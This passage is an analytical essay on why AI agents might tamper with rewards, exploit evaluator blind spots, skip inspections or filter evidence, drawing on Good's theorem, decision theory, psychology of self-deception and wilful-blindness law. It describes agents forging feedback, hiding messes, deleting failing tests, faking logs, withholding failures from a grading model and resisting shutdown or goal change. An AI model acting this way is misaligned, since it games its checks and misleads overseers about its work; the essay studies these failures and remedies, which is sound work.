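An agent of this kind treats approval as evidence about which utility function is right, not as a goal in itself. It therefore seems to have no reason to forge that evidence, since doing so wouldn't help it find the right function.

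The difficulty is that the robot's evidence can fit two readings of what counts. Suppose the robot has received a high reward after every job it did well. It might conclude that clean floors are what counts and the reward is a message about them, or that what counts is a high number in its reward register. Every reward so far fits both readings, because clean floors and high numbers have gone together. If the robot writes in a high number itself, that is a false message on the first reading but success on the second. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that no observation separates the message from what it refers to.

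Suppose the robot gives probability p to the reading on which only the number counts. Honest work is worth 0.6 on either reading. Writing in the number is worth 1 if only the number counts and 0 if the floors do, so its expected value is p. The robot therefore tampers if p is above 0.6. Both readings predict the same observations equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves p unchanged however long the robot works, and whether it tampers depends on what it believed before it had any evidence.

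Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the 2019 paper. They discuss agents that try to maximise the reward their users intend and treat feedback only as data about that reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from data how feedback relates to it, and the designer has to specify the relation. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want. But that assumption does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with, so an agent relying on it could misread praise it had forged.

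One reply is that designers can supply what the evidence lacks, because they need not build a robot that starts out neutral between floors and numbers. If it begins with a small enough p, it will do honest work, and nothing it experiences later would raise p. Everitt and colleagues show that if an agent's relation between feedback and intended reward is correctly specified, the only change it would want in its feedback is for it to be more informative. This result requires a few conditions, such as that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Even this motive could go too far, and they mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

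A different reply does not require specifying the relation. The agent asks what feedback it *would have* received if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Forging praise now cannot change the answer. But the agent must learn how its user's feedback arises well enough to predict it in a situation that never happened. It may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

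The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has described the task as giving an agent a stable pointer to value, one that keeps referring to the valued thing itself rather than shifting to the signal. Both replies suggest ways to build such a pointer. Neither shows that an agent would acquire one just by learning from more data, so designers have to ensure that an agent scores states and can't assume it will do so because it is intelligent.

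### Plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes

Even if the designers give the robot a sound utility function over states, it must still predict what each plan would do, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong. In 2022, researchers in alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, debated what happens when an agent searches for plans that its own evaluator rates highly.

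Random errors in evaluation can make the robot choose worse when it searches more plans, even if it touches no sensor and edits no memory. Suppose its evaluator makes a random error on each worthless plan, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating will average about 0.85 among three such plans, about 3.2 among a thousand, and about 4.9 among a million. If there is also one plan worth 2, and the evaluator rates it correctly, that plan will usually win against three worthless ones but almost always lose against a thousand.

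Real errors are less random than this, which can make them easier for a thorough search to exploit. Suppose the robot learned its model in offices where people put rugs only on clean floors. It may then predict that any floor with a rug on it is clean. Covering a stain with a rug will score well, because it takes a few seconds and the model predicts a spotless room. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that also hides messes under material it can't see through, but the cause here is different. This robot uses a state-based score, its present utility function and its present model, and it still hides the mess. The claim that its model predicts no benefit from blinding is false in this case.

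Some took this as a reason not to build agents that aim to find highly rated plans. An agent that wants high ratings has reason to look for the evaluator's blind spots, and will find more of them as it becomes more capable. Its designers would need an evaluator that correctly judges every plan the agent could think of. On this view, they would do better to build an agent that wants clean floors and uses its evaluations as a guide. A cook who tastes the soup while adding salt relies on an internal judgment, but wants to make good soup and isn't looking for a drug that makes everything taste delicious.

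Such an agent could still make mistakes about rugs, but it wouldn't be searching for them. If it can predict its own thinking, it may also notice that rating a million strange plans and choosing the highest-rated one tends to produce bad results. It would then have a reason to search differently, because a plan that only fools it leaves the floor dirty.

Critics answered that this moves the difficulty into training. If trainers mistake a rug-covered floor for a clean one and reward the robot, they may instil a desire for floors that look clean. The robot will then pursue that desire with all its ability, without having to fool an evaluator. Directly instilled values can therefore be wrong in the same way an evaluator can. To instil the right values, trainers must judge the robot's behaviour correctly, which is the task they needed a good evaluator for.

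They also questioned how high the standard for an evaluator has to be. The evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its remaining errors. An evaluator that sees the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself is more likely to notice that the rug is there to hide something. Considering only three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something must have selected those three from all the others.

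Defenders of the distinction replied that one kind of error is more dangerous than the other. Someone who cares slightly too much about exam results and too little about learning will probably still do well at school. But a small error in an evaluator does more harm when a capable agent is looking for it. One critic answered that people often talk themselves into disastrous ideas even when nobody is trying to deceive them and they have considered fairly few alternatives.

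The critics seem right that making an agent want clean floors is no easier than building a good evaluator, or at least nobody has shown that it is easier. But their reply doesn't rescue the original argument. If both designs depend on trainers who can tell a clean floor from a covered one, judging plans by present values and beliefs removes the motive for self-blinding only where those values and beliefs are already accurate about the act being judged. They probably are for a simple act like closing one's eyes, but this is much less certain for an agent that decides which files to open, which tests to run and which results to summarise.

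### Agents with no utility function to consult

The argument also assumes that the agent has separate parts: a utility function, a model and a procedure that uses both to compare plans. A trained neural network may have no such parts. Its designers adjust millions or billions of numbers until its behaviour earns more reward, and those adjustments produce whatever it does in place of planning. It may avoid failing tests only because doing so earned reward in training. The question of whether such a system uses its present or its future utility function may have no answer.

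Where the question makes sense, the answer may depend on details of training that the designer chose for other reasons, such as speed. Two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, both estimate how much reward will follow from an action. SARSA bases its estimate on what the agent actually does next, and Q-learning on the best thing it could do next. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally produce agents that take future changes to their goals into account, and so have a reason to resist them, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore such changes.

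Everitt and colleagues warn in the 2016 paper that an agent built to maximise the utility it registers at each step, as in conventional reinforcement learning, has an incentive to modify itself. The 2019 paper on tampering offers design principles but leaves it to later work to turn them into practical algorithms and test whether they have the intended effect.

The 2026 experiments described earlier suggest that this gap matters. In Çağatan and Zhao's tomato garden, GPT-5-mini's observed reward exceeded its real performance and Qwen3-235B-Instruct's did not, but neither model had a utility function that anyone could inspect to predict the difference. An argument about what an ideal planner would choose also would not have predicted that most of Metoyer's agents would fail to learn their task.

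Designers can still build parts of the argument into the system around a model. Lyu and colleagues' frozen rubrics do this by holding the work to the standard in force when it began. But a frozen rubric doesn't control what information reaches the model that marks the work. If the copy leaves a failure out of what it hands back, the marking model will apply the rubric faithfully to an incomplete account.

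## When it is rational to refuse free information

An agent that scores plans by its present beliefs and values gains nothing by blinding itself, but this alone gives it no reason to keep observing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that supplies a reason, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why we should bother to make new observations. Good showed that someone with a choice to make can never expect to do worse by observing first, as long as observing is free.

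Calling information "free" assumes, among other things, that looking at it won't lower the agent's score. If the score depends on what the agent knows, looking may lower it, and the agent may then rationally give something up to stay ignorant. The proof that free information is worth having also fails in some cases where refusing to look is sensible.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts. It can choose now, or it can first learn which of several possible results is true and choose afterwards. Exactly one of the results will turn out to be true. Write EU(A | e) for the expected utility of act A once the agent has learned result e. The theorem is

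Σ P(e) · max EU(A | e) ≥ max EU(A)

The left side is the value of looking first. The agent takes the best act given each result, and the sum averages over the results. The right side is the value of the act that is best now. The difference is the value of information, which is zero if the same act is best whatever the result and positive otherwise.

To prove this, let A\* be the act that is best now. The agent can still choose A\* after any result e, so the best act at that point is worth at least EU(A\* | e). The left side is therefore at least Σ P(e) · EU(A\* | e). This sum equals EU(A\*), the right side, because what the agent now expects from an act is the average of what it would expect after each result.

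In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants the highest total income can do at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one on the whole country. The theorem concerns only averages, so an unlucky agent may still learn something true but misleading.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in unpublished notes in the 1920s. Skyrms also spells out what the proof takes for granted:

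- Looking is free, so it costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Looking does not change the state. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. He finally assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- Looking does not change the utilities. An act in a given state is worth the same whether or not the agent knows what the state is.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise and then choose the best act. To conditionalise is to adopt, as the new probability of anything, its old probability given what one has learned. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to insert a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he sees.

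### What an inspection is worth

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a company should ship a product that is faulty with probability 0.2. Shipping yields +10 if the product is sound and −50 if it is faulty, and holding it back yields 0. Without an inspection, the expected value of shipping is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so the agent should hold the product back.

With a free and perfect inspection, the agent can ship the sound products and hold the faulty ones. The expected value of doing so is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the value of the information is also 8.

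This number helps to distinguish self-blinding from a reasonable refusal to inspect. If inspecting took 9 points off the agent's payoff, the agent would be right to refuse. If only one product in a hundred were faulty, shipping unseen would be worth 9.4 points and inspecting first would be worth 9.9 before any deduction, so the agent would be right to refuse even if inspecting took off only 1 point.

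### A penalty for knowing

Now suppose the company tells the agent not to *knowingly* ship faulty products. The agent earns 10 points whenever it ships, and loses 50 points only if it ships while believing the product is faulty, meaning that it thinks a fault is more likely than not. This is a belief-triggered rule, which an agent breaks only if it believes or knows a certain thing.

| Plan | Real value | Score under the belief-triggered rule |
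|---|---|---|
| Hold without looking | 0 | 0 |
| Ship without looking | −2 | 10 |
| Inspect, then ship only if sound | 8 | 8 |

Shipping unseen is now certain to score 10, because an agent that puts the chance of a fault at 0.2 doesn't believe the product is faulty. Inspecting scores 8 on average, because one time in five the agent finds a fault and has to hold the product. The agent would give up as many as 2 points to avoid inspecting, although shipping unseen is really worth −2.

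Raising the penalty from 50 points to 5,000 would not change the scores in the table, because the agent never incurs it. A higher fault rate makes the problem worse. If the probability of a fault is q, inspecting scores 10(1 − q), so the agent would give up as many as 10q points to avoid inspecting. At q = 0.4 it would give up 4 points, even though shipping without inspection would really be worth −14. The motive to avoid inspecting is strongest when q is just below the level at which the agent would count as believing that the product is faulty.

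The agent might still accept other checks. Suppose a rough inspection leaves it with a fault probability of 0.1 two times in three, and 0.4 one time in three. This inspection is worth about 2.7 points to the company, because an agent scored on real outcomes would ship after the better result and hold after the worse one. Under the belief-triggered rule, the agent loses nothing by running it, since neither result makes a fault more likely than not. The agent could therefore run this check, appear diligent, and refuse only the inspection that would reveal whether there is a fault.

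None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because the rule violates the theorem's assumption about utilities. Under the rule, shipping a faulty product scores 10 if the agent doesn't know about the fault and −40 if it does. The graph Skyrms uses to explain the theorem also shows what has gone wrong. Here, it plots the agent's best available score against the probability p that the product is faulty. With the real values, the line falls as 10 − 60p until it reaches 0 at p = 1/6, and then stays flat. This line is convex, so the average of two points on it is never below the line. An inspection moves the agent from p = 0.2, where its best score is 0, to either p = 0 or p = 1, for an expected best score of 8.

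Under the belief-triggered rule, the line stays at 10 until p passes one half, then drops to 0. The inspection leads to the same two endpoints, with the same average of 8, but the agent starts from 10, so inspecting lowers its average by 2.

The remedy is to penalize every faulty shipment the company discovers, whether or not the agent knew about the fault. Shipping without inspecting then scores −2 again, and inspecting scores 8. This removes the agent's motive to avoid inspecting even if the company catches few of the faults. If it discovers only one faulty shipment in ten, shipping a known fault scores 10 − 6 = 4 points on average, so the agent will do it, which is bad for the customers. But the agent expects 8.8 points whether it inspects or not, so it has no reason to avoid looking.

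The agent would have a reason to refuse the inspection if inspecting left a record that helped the company find the fault. If the record made discovery certain, inspecting would score 8 and shipping without inspecting would score 8.8. Outcome-based charges therefore work best when the chance of discovery doesn't depend on whether the agent looked.

When an outcome comes to light too late to penalize, or never does, a designer could instead penalize the agent in proportion to p, the probability of a fault, so that shipping scores 10 − 60p. This also restores the value of looking, but it gives the agent a reason to understate p. Laws that punish only knowing wrongdoing raise the same difficulty with people who deliberately avoid finding out.

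### Ignorance that is worth having

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld describe a taxi passenger on the way to a murder mystery who might well pay the driver not to reveal who did it, because ignorance is part of what the passenger wants. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give similar examples of a friend who offers to tell you the end of a novel or the details of your surprise party. They don't count this information as free, because having it directly changes how much the outcome is worth.

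*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a 2021 blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, looks more closely at the novel. A reader who finds out the villain's name learns both who the villain is and that they now know it. Only the second spoils the book, because the story would have been just as enjoyable with any other villain.

An agent under the belief-triggered rule is in the same position. If it inspects a faulty product, it learns about the fault and also becomes an agent that knows about the fault, which is what the penalty depends on. This exception to Good's theorem describes self-blinding more closely than the others do, but it doesn't excuse it, because the company never wanted an ignorant agent and its customers receive the faulty products, whereas the passenger wants suspense and bears any harm from not knowing.

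Some tests depend on the test-taker's ignorance. If an agent declines to read the answers before an exam, the exam can still measure what it was meant to, so the agent's ignorance makes the evaluation more accurate. The shipping agent's ignorance, by contrast, makes its score less accurate.

### When a choice is evidence

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory rates each act by how good an outcome you should expect if you learn that you will do it. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains the million. Causal decision theory rates each act only by what it would bring about, and recommends taking both boxes because their contents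 are already fixed.

Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box to Newcomb's problem, and supposes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An evidential agent will refuse to look, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory and holds for causal decision theory.

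Schwarz disputes the second half of this. In one of his cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, one black and one white, you would pick if you had no evidence about either, and has put $1 in it. Someone then hands you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90% confident that it is right. If you don't read the note, you can expect to get the dollar. If you do, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Schwarz argues that a causal agent should leave the note unread.

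These cases require someone to have arranged the world to fit a prediction of the agent's choice. In an ordinary test of finished work, the product was sound or faulty before the agent considered inspecting it, and nobody made it faulty because they foresaw an inspection. An evidential agent might still dread the bad news, but skipping the inspection would also be bad news if agents that skip inspections tend to ship more faults. This exception therefore rarely gives an agent a reason to avoid its own tests.

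Refusing is more reasonable when the test would change the state, as Costello's did. An agent may sensibly decline a test that would delete a customer's live data, even if it would learn a great deal.

### When the answer leaves the agent worse placed to act

Bradley and Steele consider agents with imprecise beliefs, which a range of probabilities represents better than a single number. In one example, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. You can accept a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and costs 1 if it is white.

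Before you learn which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. Once you learn which urn it was, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because either urn might hold only white marbles or only black ones. If you always choose the option with the best worst case, you will then decline the bet and get 0, whichever urn it was, so you would pay up to 1 not to be told.

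Bradley and Steele favour a decision rule that sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to. The exception covers only information that makes the agent less sure of something it needs to know. An agent couldn't refuse a perfect inspection on these grounds, because the result moves the probability of a fault to 0 or 1. But it might have grounds for refusing to learn which of two unfamiliar factories made the product.

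Ahmed and Salow describe an observation that predictably misleads. A clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. A glance tells you the position only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you think the position is probably even when it is odd. If the hand is at an even position, you think it is probably odd. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. You would buy neither without looking, but after looking you would buy the losing one every time.

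Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it requires exactly one of the possible observations to be true, and here they overlap. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that someone might reasonably be most confident in the middle position, and would then do well to look. They argue only that perception needn't work that way. The example matters for self-evaluation if an agent knows that one of its tests tends to mislead it. The agent should then stop relying on that test, but it has no reason to avoid better ones.

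Their other counterexample involves an agent that values certainty more than expected utility theory allows. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. A single draw of a number from 1 to 100 can decide the outcomes in both choices, with the options in each pair differing only if the number is 11 or lower. Anyone with both preferences who learned that it was 11 or lower would then face the same decision in both cases, so in at least one of them they would no longer firmly prefer the option they had preferred before. That gives them a reason to refuse the information, but whether it is a good reason depends on whether such preferences are rational, which is disputed.

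### Doubting one's own reaction

The assumption that an agent will conditionalise is the one that real agents are most likely to doubt. Neth (2023) points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof requires the agent to be *certain* that it will conditionalise. Even an agent that always updates perfectly may have good reason to be unsure that it will.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin that may be biased. On a small bet she wins or loses $1, and on a large one she wins $2 or loses $10. At first she has no reason to favour either side, so she would lose nothing by not betting. If the first flip lands heads, the chance of a second head rises to 2/3. The small bet on heads is then worth 1/3 and the large one −2. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact to the first flip and take the large bet. Watching it is therefore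 worth

(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. She should then look away, even though the information is free and relevant.

Neth uses the same idea to explain why it can make sense to avoid some medical tests, or not to check investments every day. He notes that AI agents can malfunction too. He proves that, under certain conditions, for any agent with the slightest doubt about its updating, there is a possible choice in which it should refuse free information.

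A self-evaluating agent could use that result to excuse almost anything, so the size of the doubt matters. Suppose the shipping agent fears that it will misread the inspection, and so ship a faulty product or hold a sound one, with probability ε. Inspecting is then worth 8(1 − ε) − 10ε = 8 − 18ε. This stays above zero, the value of holding without looking, until ε reaches 4/9. Refusing to inspect therefore makes sense only if the agent expects to misread nearly half of its inspections. For a weaker test or a riskier decision, a smaller doubt would justify refusing.

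The point also matters for whether an agent will accept correction. In a 2017 model called the off-switch game, an AI agent that is uncertain about human preferences always defers to a human, who may switch it off. The model relies on information never having negative value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the agent might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it isn't certain to learn what people actually prefer.

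An agent can also reasonably refuse a review because it suspects the review will flatter its work. Skyrms shows that a version of Good's theorem holds for any change of belief that the agent regards as learning. For a change to count as learning, the agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. The inspection satisfies this, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. But suppose the agent knows from experience that rereading its own work lowers its estimate of a fault from 0.2 to 0.1 on average, however good the work is. By its own present standards, it would not be learning about faults by rereading. Skyrms notes that the condition rules out deliberation "designed to generate good news". The agent would be acting honestly if it skipped the rereading and ran a proper test.

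### Acting on an answer without learning it

Ahmed and Salow propose a principle to replace "look before you leap". A rational agent, they argue, will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free, but it needn't learn the answer. Someone betting on a coin could program a computer to place a different bet depending on what the coin is made of, and never find out the material. The agent can still choose the same act for every answer, so it keeps all its original options and gains some new ones, and it can't expect to do worse.

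A thought experiment helps to tell a reasonable refusal from an evasive one. Suppose the company offers to install a gate that tests every product the agent approves and silently holds back the faulty ones. An agent that fears misreading an inspection, or one that dislikes vague probabilities, should welcome the gate, because it can approve everything and still get the full 8 points. But the agent under the belief-triggered rule scores 10 without the gate and 8 with it. It would give up as many as 2 points to keep the gate out, the same number it would give up to avoid the inspection. It objects to losing the shipments that a true answer would stop, not to learning the answer. This comparison assumes that the agent is scored on products that ship. If it were scored on approvals, it would have no reason to oppose the gate.

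What an agent does after refusing to look can also show why it refused. An agent that doubts its own judgment should make the best uninformed choice, which here is to hold the product, whereas an agent protecting its score ships it. When faults are rare enough that shipping without inspection is worthwhile anyway, both agents will ship, and only their response to the gate will distinguish them.

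## Self-deception and wilful ignorance in people, law and AI agents

An agent can avoid finding out whether its product is faulty by refusing a free inspection, or it can give itself a false belief about the product by overwriting the belief it has stored. People do both. Philosophers disagree about how people can deceive themselves into a false belief. Choosing not to find out is easier to understand, and psychologists and courts have had to work out when it counts against a person.

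### How one mind can mislead itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) uses the case of Ellen to illustrate the conflicts that self-deception seems to involve. Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class, but she never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss her grades, and feels dread when she gets an email about her performance.

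If Ellen deceives herself the way one person deceives another, two puzzles arise. The first, which philosophers call the static puzzle, is that Ellen would have to both know and not know that she is failing, because a liar knows the truth and the victim doesn't. The second, the dynamic puzzle, is that she would have to carry out a plan to mislead herself without noticing it, because a liar needs a plan that the victim doesn't see through.

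The philosopher Donald Davidson continued to compare self-deception with lying, and explained it by dividing the mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, Ellen's recognition that she is failing moves her to build up the opposite belief. She can hold both beliefs because a boundary in her mind keeps her from putting them together. Some philosophers go further and treat the deceiving part as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. But even those who think self-deception is intentional would rather not assume mental divisions that nothing else in psychology requires.

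Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, gives up the comparison with lying. Ellen doesn't need a plan or a hidden true belief, because her wish to pass can bias the way she handles evidence. She might dismiss a bad result as a marking error, or take her teacher's concern as a sign of high expectations. She might also turn her attention elsewhere, or look only where she expects good news. Mele proposes four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception:

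1. The belief they acquire is false.
2. Their motives bias the way they treat evidence about it.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the ordinary way rather than by a freak accident.
4. The evidence they have supports the opposite belief better.

Mele draws on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article warning that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers found it more convincing than light consumers, but the difference was much smaller. When the reported danger was modest, both groups of women were equally convinced. The women who were heavy consumers may have read the article more critically or less carefully, but they didn't have to believe it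 first and then talk themselves out of it in either case.

People can also distort a test of themselves without admitting it. The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, and then do it again. Before the second trial, they told some people that a longer time indicated a healthy heart, and others that a shorter time did. People tended to shift their times in the healthy direction, although this couldn't improve their hearts. Most denied trying to shift them. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it unconsciously believed they had tried. Mele replies that the wish for a healthy heart is enough to explain the shift, without supposing that they also knew what they were doing.

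Davidson objected that people have no reason to treat evidence in a biased way unless they are aware that it is against them. Mele answers that people favour vivid evidence and look for confirming examples even when they have nothing at stake, and that a wish can steer these habits without that awareness. A suspicion that she may be failing would explain Ellen's dread.

People don't believe everything they would like to be true. In later work, Mele suggests that whether they do depends on which mistake would be worse for them. This helps to explain how the belief-triggered rule for shipping products could bias an agent. The agent loses 10 points if it wrongly thinks that a sound product is faulty, but nothing if it wrongly thinks that a faulty product is sound. Any process that shaped the agent's beliefs to minimise these losses would therefore push it towards believing that its products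 are sound.

### An agent that filters its evidence

Mele's account is a better fit than Davidson's for a machine that filters its own evidence, because it doesn't require us to find two contradictory beliefs or a secret intention in a neural network. Suppose a coding agent has learned to skim error messages and read reports of success closely because doing so brought reward, and it then concludes that a broken program works. People can dispute whether the agent has desires, but its training explains why its mistakes favour good news, just as Ellen's wish explains hers.

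The fourth condition would exclude some of the worst cases. If the agent deletes the only failing test, its remaining evidence may favour the conclusion that its program works. Mele recognises that people who gather evidence selectively can end up in the same position, so he doesn't regard the condition as necessary. Davidson and others do require something like it. For self-evaluation, Mele's choice seems better, since otherwise an agent could avoid counting as self-deceived by filtering its evidence more thoroughly.

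Davidson's division of the mind describes some AI systems well. If one copy of a model does the work and another grades it, the first may have information about a failure that never reaches the second. The system as a whole then both has and lacks the information, which isn't puzzling because the two copies are separate parts of it.

Other philosophers solve the puzzles by spreading the deception over time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official destroys the records of a crime and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget doing so. A year later, the official reads the diary and believes it. Critics reply that most human self-deception happens faster than this. But software agents often lose their working memory between sessions, so one that faked a log could soon be misled by it.

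### Choosing not to know

In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. They classify its motives by what the ignorance does for the person. Some motives are harmless, such as keeping a surprise or judging impartially. Two are closer to self-blinding. People may avoid information to protect themselves from fear, disappointment or regret, as when someone at risk of an incurable disease declines a genetic test. They may also avoid it to escape responsibility, since they can later say they did not know.

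Deliberate ignorance need not involve a false belief. Someone who declines a genetic test for a disease can still know that they might have it. Even a person who has a false belief may not be self-deceived. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, people who would admit to ignoring evidence that threatened a cherished belief are wilfully ignorant. To be self-deceived, they must also be wrong about themselves, for example by thinking that they had weighed the evidence fairly.

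Kornhauser distinguishes a direct decision not to know a fact from an indirect one, in which a person chooses to know something else instead. An agent makes the direct decision when it refuses to run a difficult test. If it spends all its testing time on easy tests instead, it may avoid the same result while looking diligent.

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people avoid information so that they can act selfishly. Each subject chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and the choice also decided what another person received. The subject did not know which of two versions of the payments applied.

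| Version | Other person's payment if the subject takes $6 | Other person's payment if the subject takes $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $1 | $5 |
| Interests agree | $5 | $1 |

Subjects could click a button to find out for free which version applied, but 44% chose without looking. Dana and colleagues told a separate group from the start that their interests conflicted with the other person's, and about three-quarters of that group gave up the extra dollar.

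The two versions were equally likely, so a subject who looked and then always did what was better for the other person would earn $5.50 on average, and the other person would get $5. A subject who took the $6 without looking would earn 50 cents more, and the other person would get $3 on average. Taking the $5 without looking would also leave the other person with $3 on average, so subjects who had decided not to look had no reason to give up the extra dollar. Dana and colleagues called this kind of excuse "moral wiggle room".

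Later studies have found much the same. Grossman and Hua (2025) combined 14 of them in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, never learned how their choice would affect the other person. The share ranged from 16% to 73%. It was lower when information was cheaper or fairness cost less, and higher under time pressure. Some studies found no effect, including some in Norway and some involving donations.

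How often people stay ignorant also depends a good deal on how the choice is set up. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when subjects had to act to see the payments, less common when they had to choose whether to see them, and rarest when they would see them unless they declined.

Some of the 45% were not looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua note that inattention may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance, and that a few people avoid the information to commit themselves to being generous. The best evidence of evasion is that subjects readily overrode the default and looked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. A similar comparison would help show why an AI agent skips a test. If it does so only when a failure would count against it, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason.

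### What observers infer from a refusal to look

People blame someone who chose to stay ignorant more harshly than someone who had no chance to know, but less harshly than someone who knew. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) traces this to three inferences. Observers suspect that the person already had some idea of the fact they avoided, doubt that knowing it would have changed what they did, and conclude that they don't care much about others.

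In one study, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing it was harmful. They thought the executive was more likely to have launched it even knowing of the harm if the ignorance was deliberate. Whether the ignorance was deliberate mattered less to their judgments when the researchers told them what the executive would have done if informed. In another study, participants blamed ignorant people less when finding out would have been costly.

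Observers have some reason to think the executive would have gone ahead anyway, since a person who declines free information may have already decided. But the agent under the belief-triggered rule refuses the inspection because the result might stop it. Some of Dana and colleagues' subjects probably avoided information for the same reason. Only about a quarter kept the extra dollar when they knew what it would cost the other person, but 44% chose not to find out when given the choice.

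Some legal theorists hold that a wilfully ignorant wrongdoer is as culpable as a knowing one only if they would have done the same thing with full knowledge. By this standard, the shipping agent is less culpable than one that ships known faults. That may be a fair judgment of its character, but customers receive the same faulty product from either agent.

### When the law counts ignorance as knowledge

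American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a crime requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment, and said he hadn't known it was there. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him if he was ignorant only because he had consciously tried to avoid learning the truth. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction.

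Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, objected in his dissent that the trial judge's instruction did not require the jury to find that the driver thought drugs were probably in the car. The jury could even have convicted a driver who sincerely believed there were none.

The Supreme Court set out two conditions for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It is not enough for the defendant to have been reckless, by merely knowing of a substantial risk, or negligent, by failing to know of one they should have known of.

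In that case, a subsidiary of Global-Tech bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it had no American patent markings, and copied almost everything except its outward appearance. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer found no infringement, an honest opinion based on incomplete information, like the grade a model gives to work when its input leaves out the work's failures. The Court saw no plausible reason to withhold the fact except to be able to deny knowledge later, and held the company liable.

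Both conditions can be hard to prove. A belief leaves no direct trace, so a court has to infer it from what the defendant did and from what anyone in that position would have suspected. Avoidance is easiest to prove when it involves an act, such as deleting a file or hiding a fact from a lawyer. Someone who never asks may have done nothing a court can point to. Indirect ignorance is even harder to prove, because the twenty easy tests were real tests.

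The requirement of a high probability also leaves some deliberate ignorance uncovered. The shipping agent gained by avoiding its inspection when it thought the chance of a fault was only one in five, which is not a high probability. The doctrine lowers how certain a defendant must be before ignorance is no longer a defence, but an agent whose suspicion is just below the new threshold can still gain by not looking.

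### Whether believing one's own story helps

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the false story, and may give the lie away by voice or manner. Someone who believes the false story avoids both problems, and may face less retaliation if the truth comes out.

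Critics have questioned most steps of this argument. People are poor at detecting lies, so liars may gain little from believing their own lies. Some data suggest that people who often deceive themselves seem less trustworthy to others, and the self-deceiver is often the only person deceived. A person who didn't care about the truth could deceive others just as well, without losing track of the facts. Overconfidence may also be useful in itself, because it leads people to attempt more, or self-deception may be merely a by-product of how the mind works.

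Inflated self-assessment is evidently common. In a survey Mele cites of a million American high-school seniors, a quarter placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. But all of these theories would predict that, so such surveys don't settle which is right.

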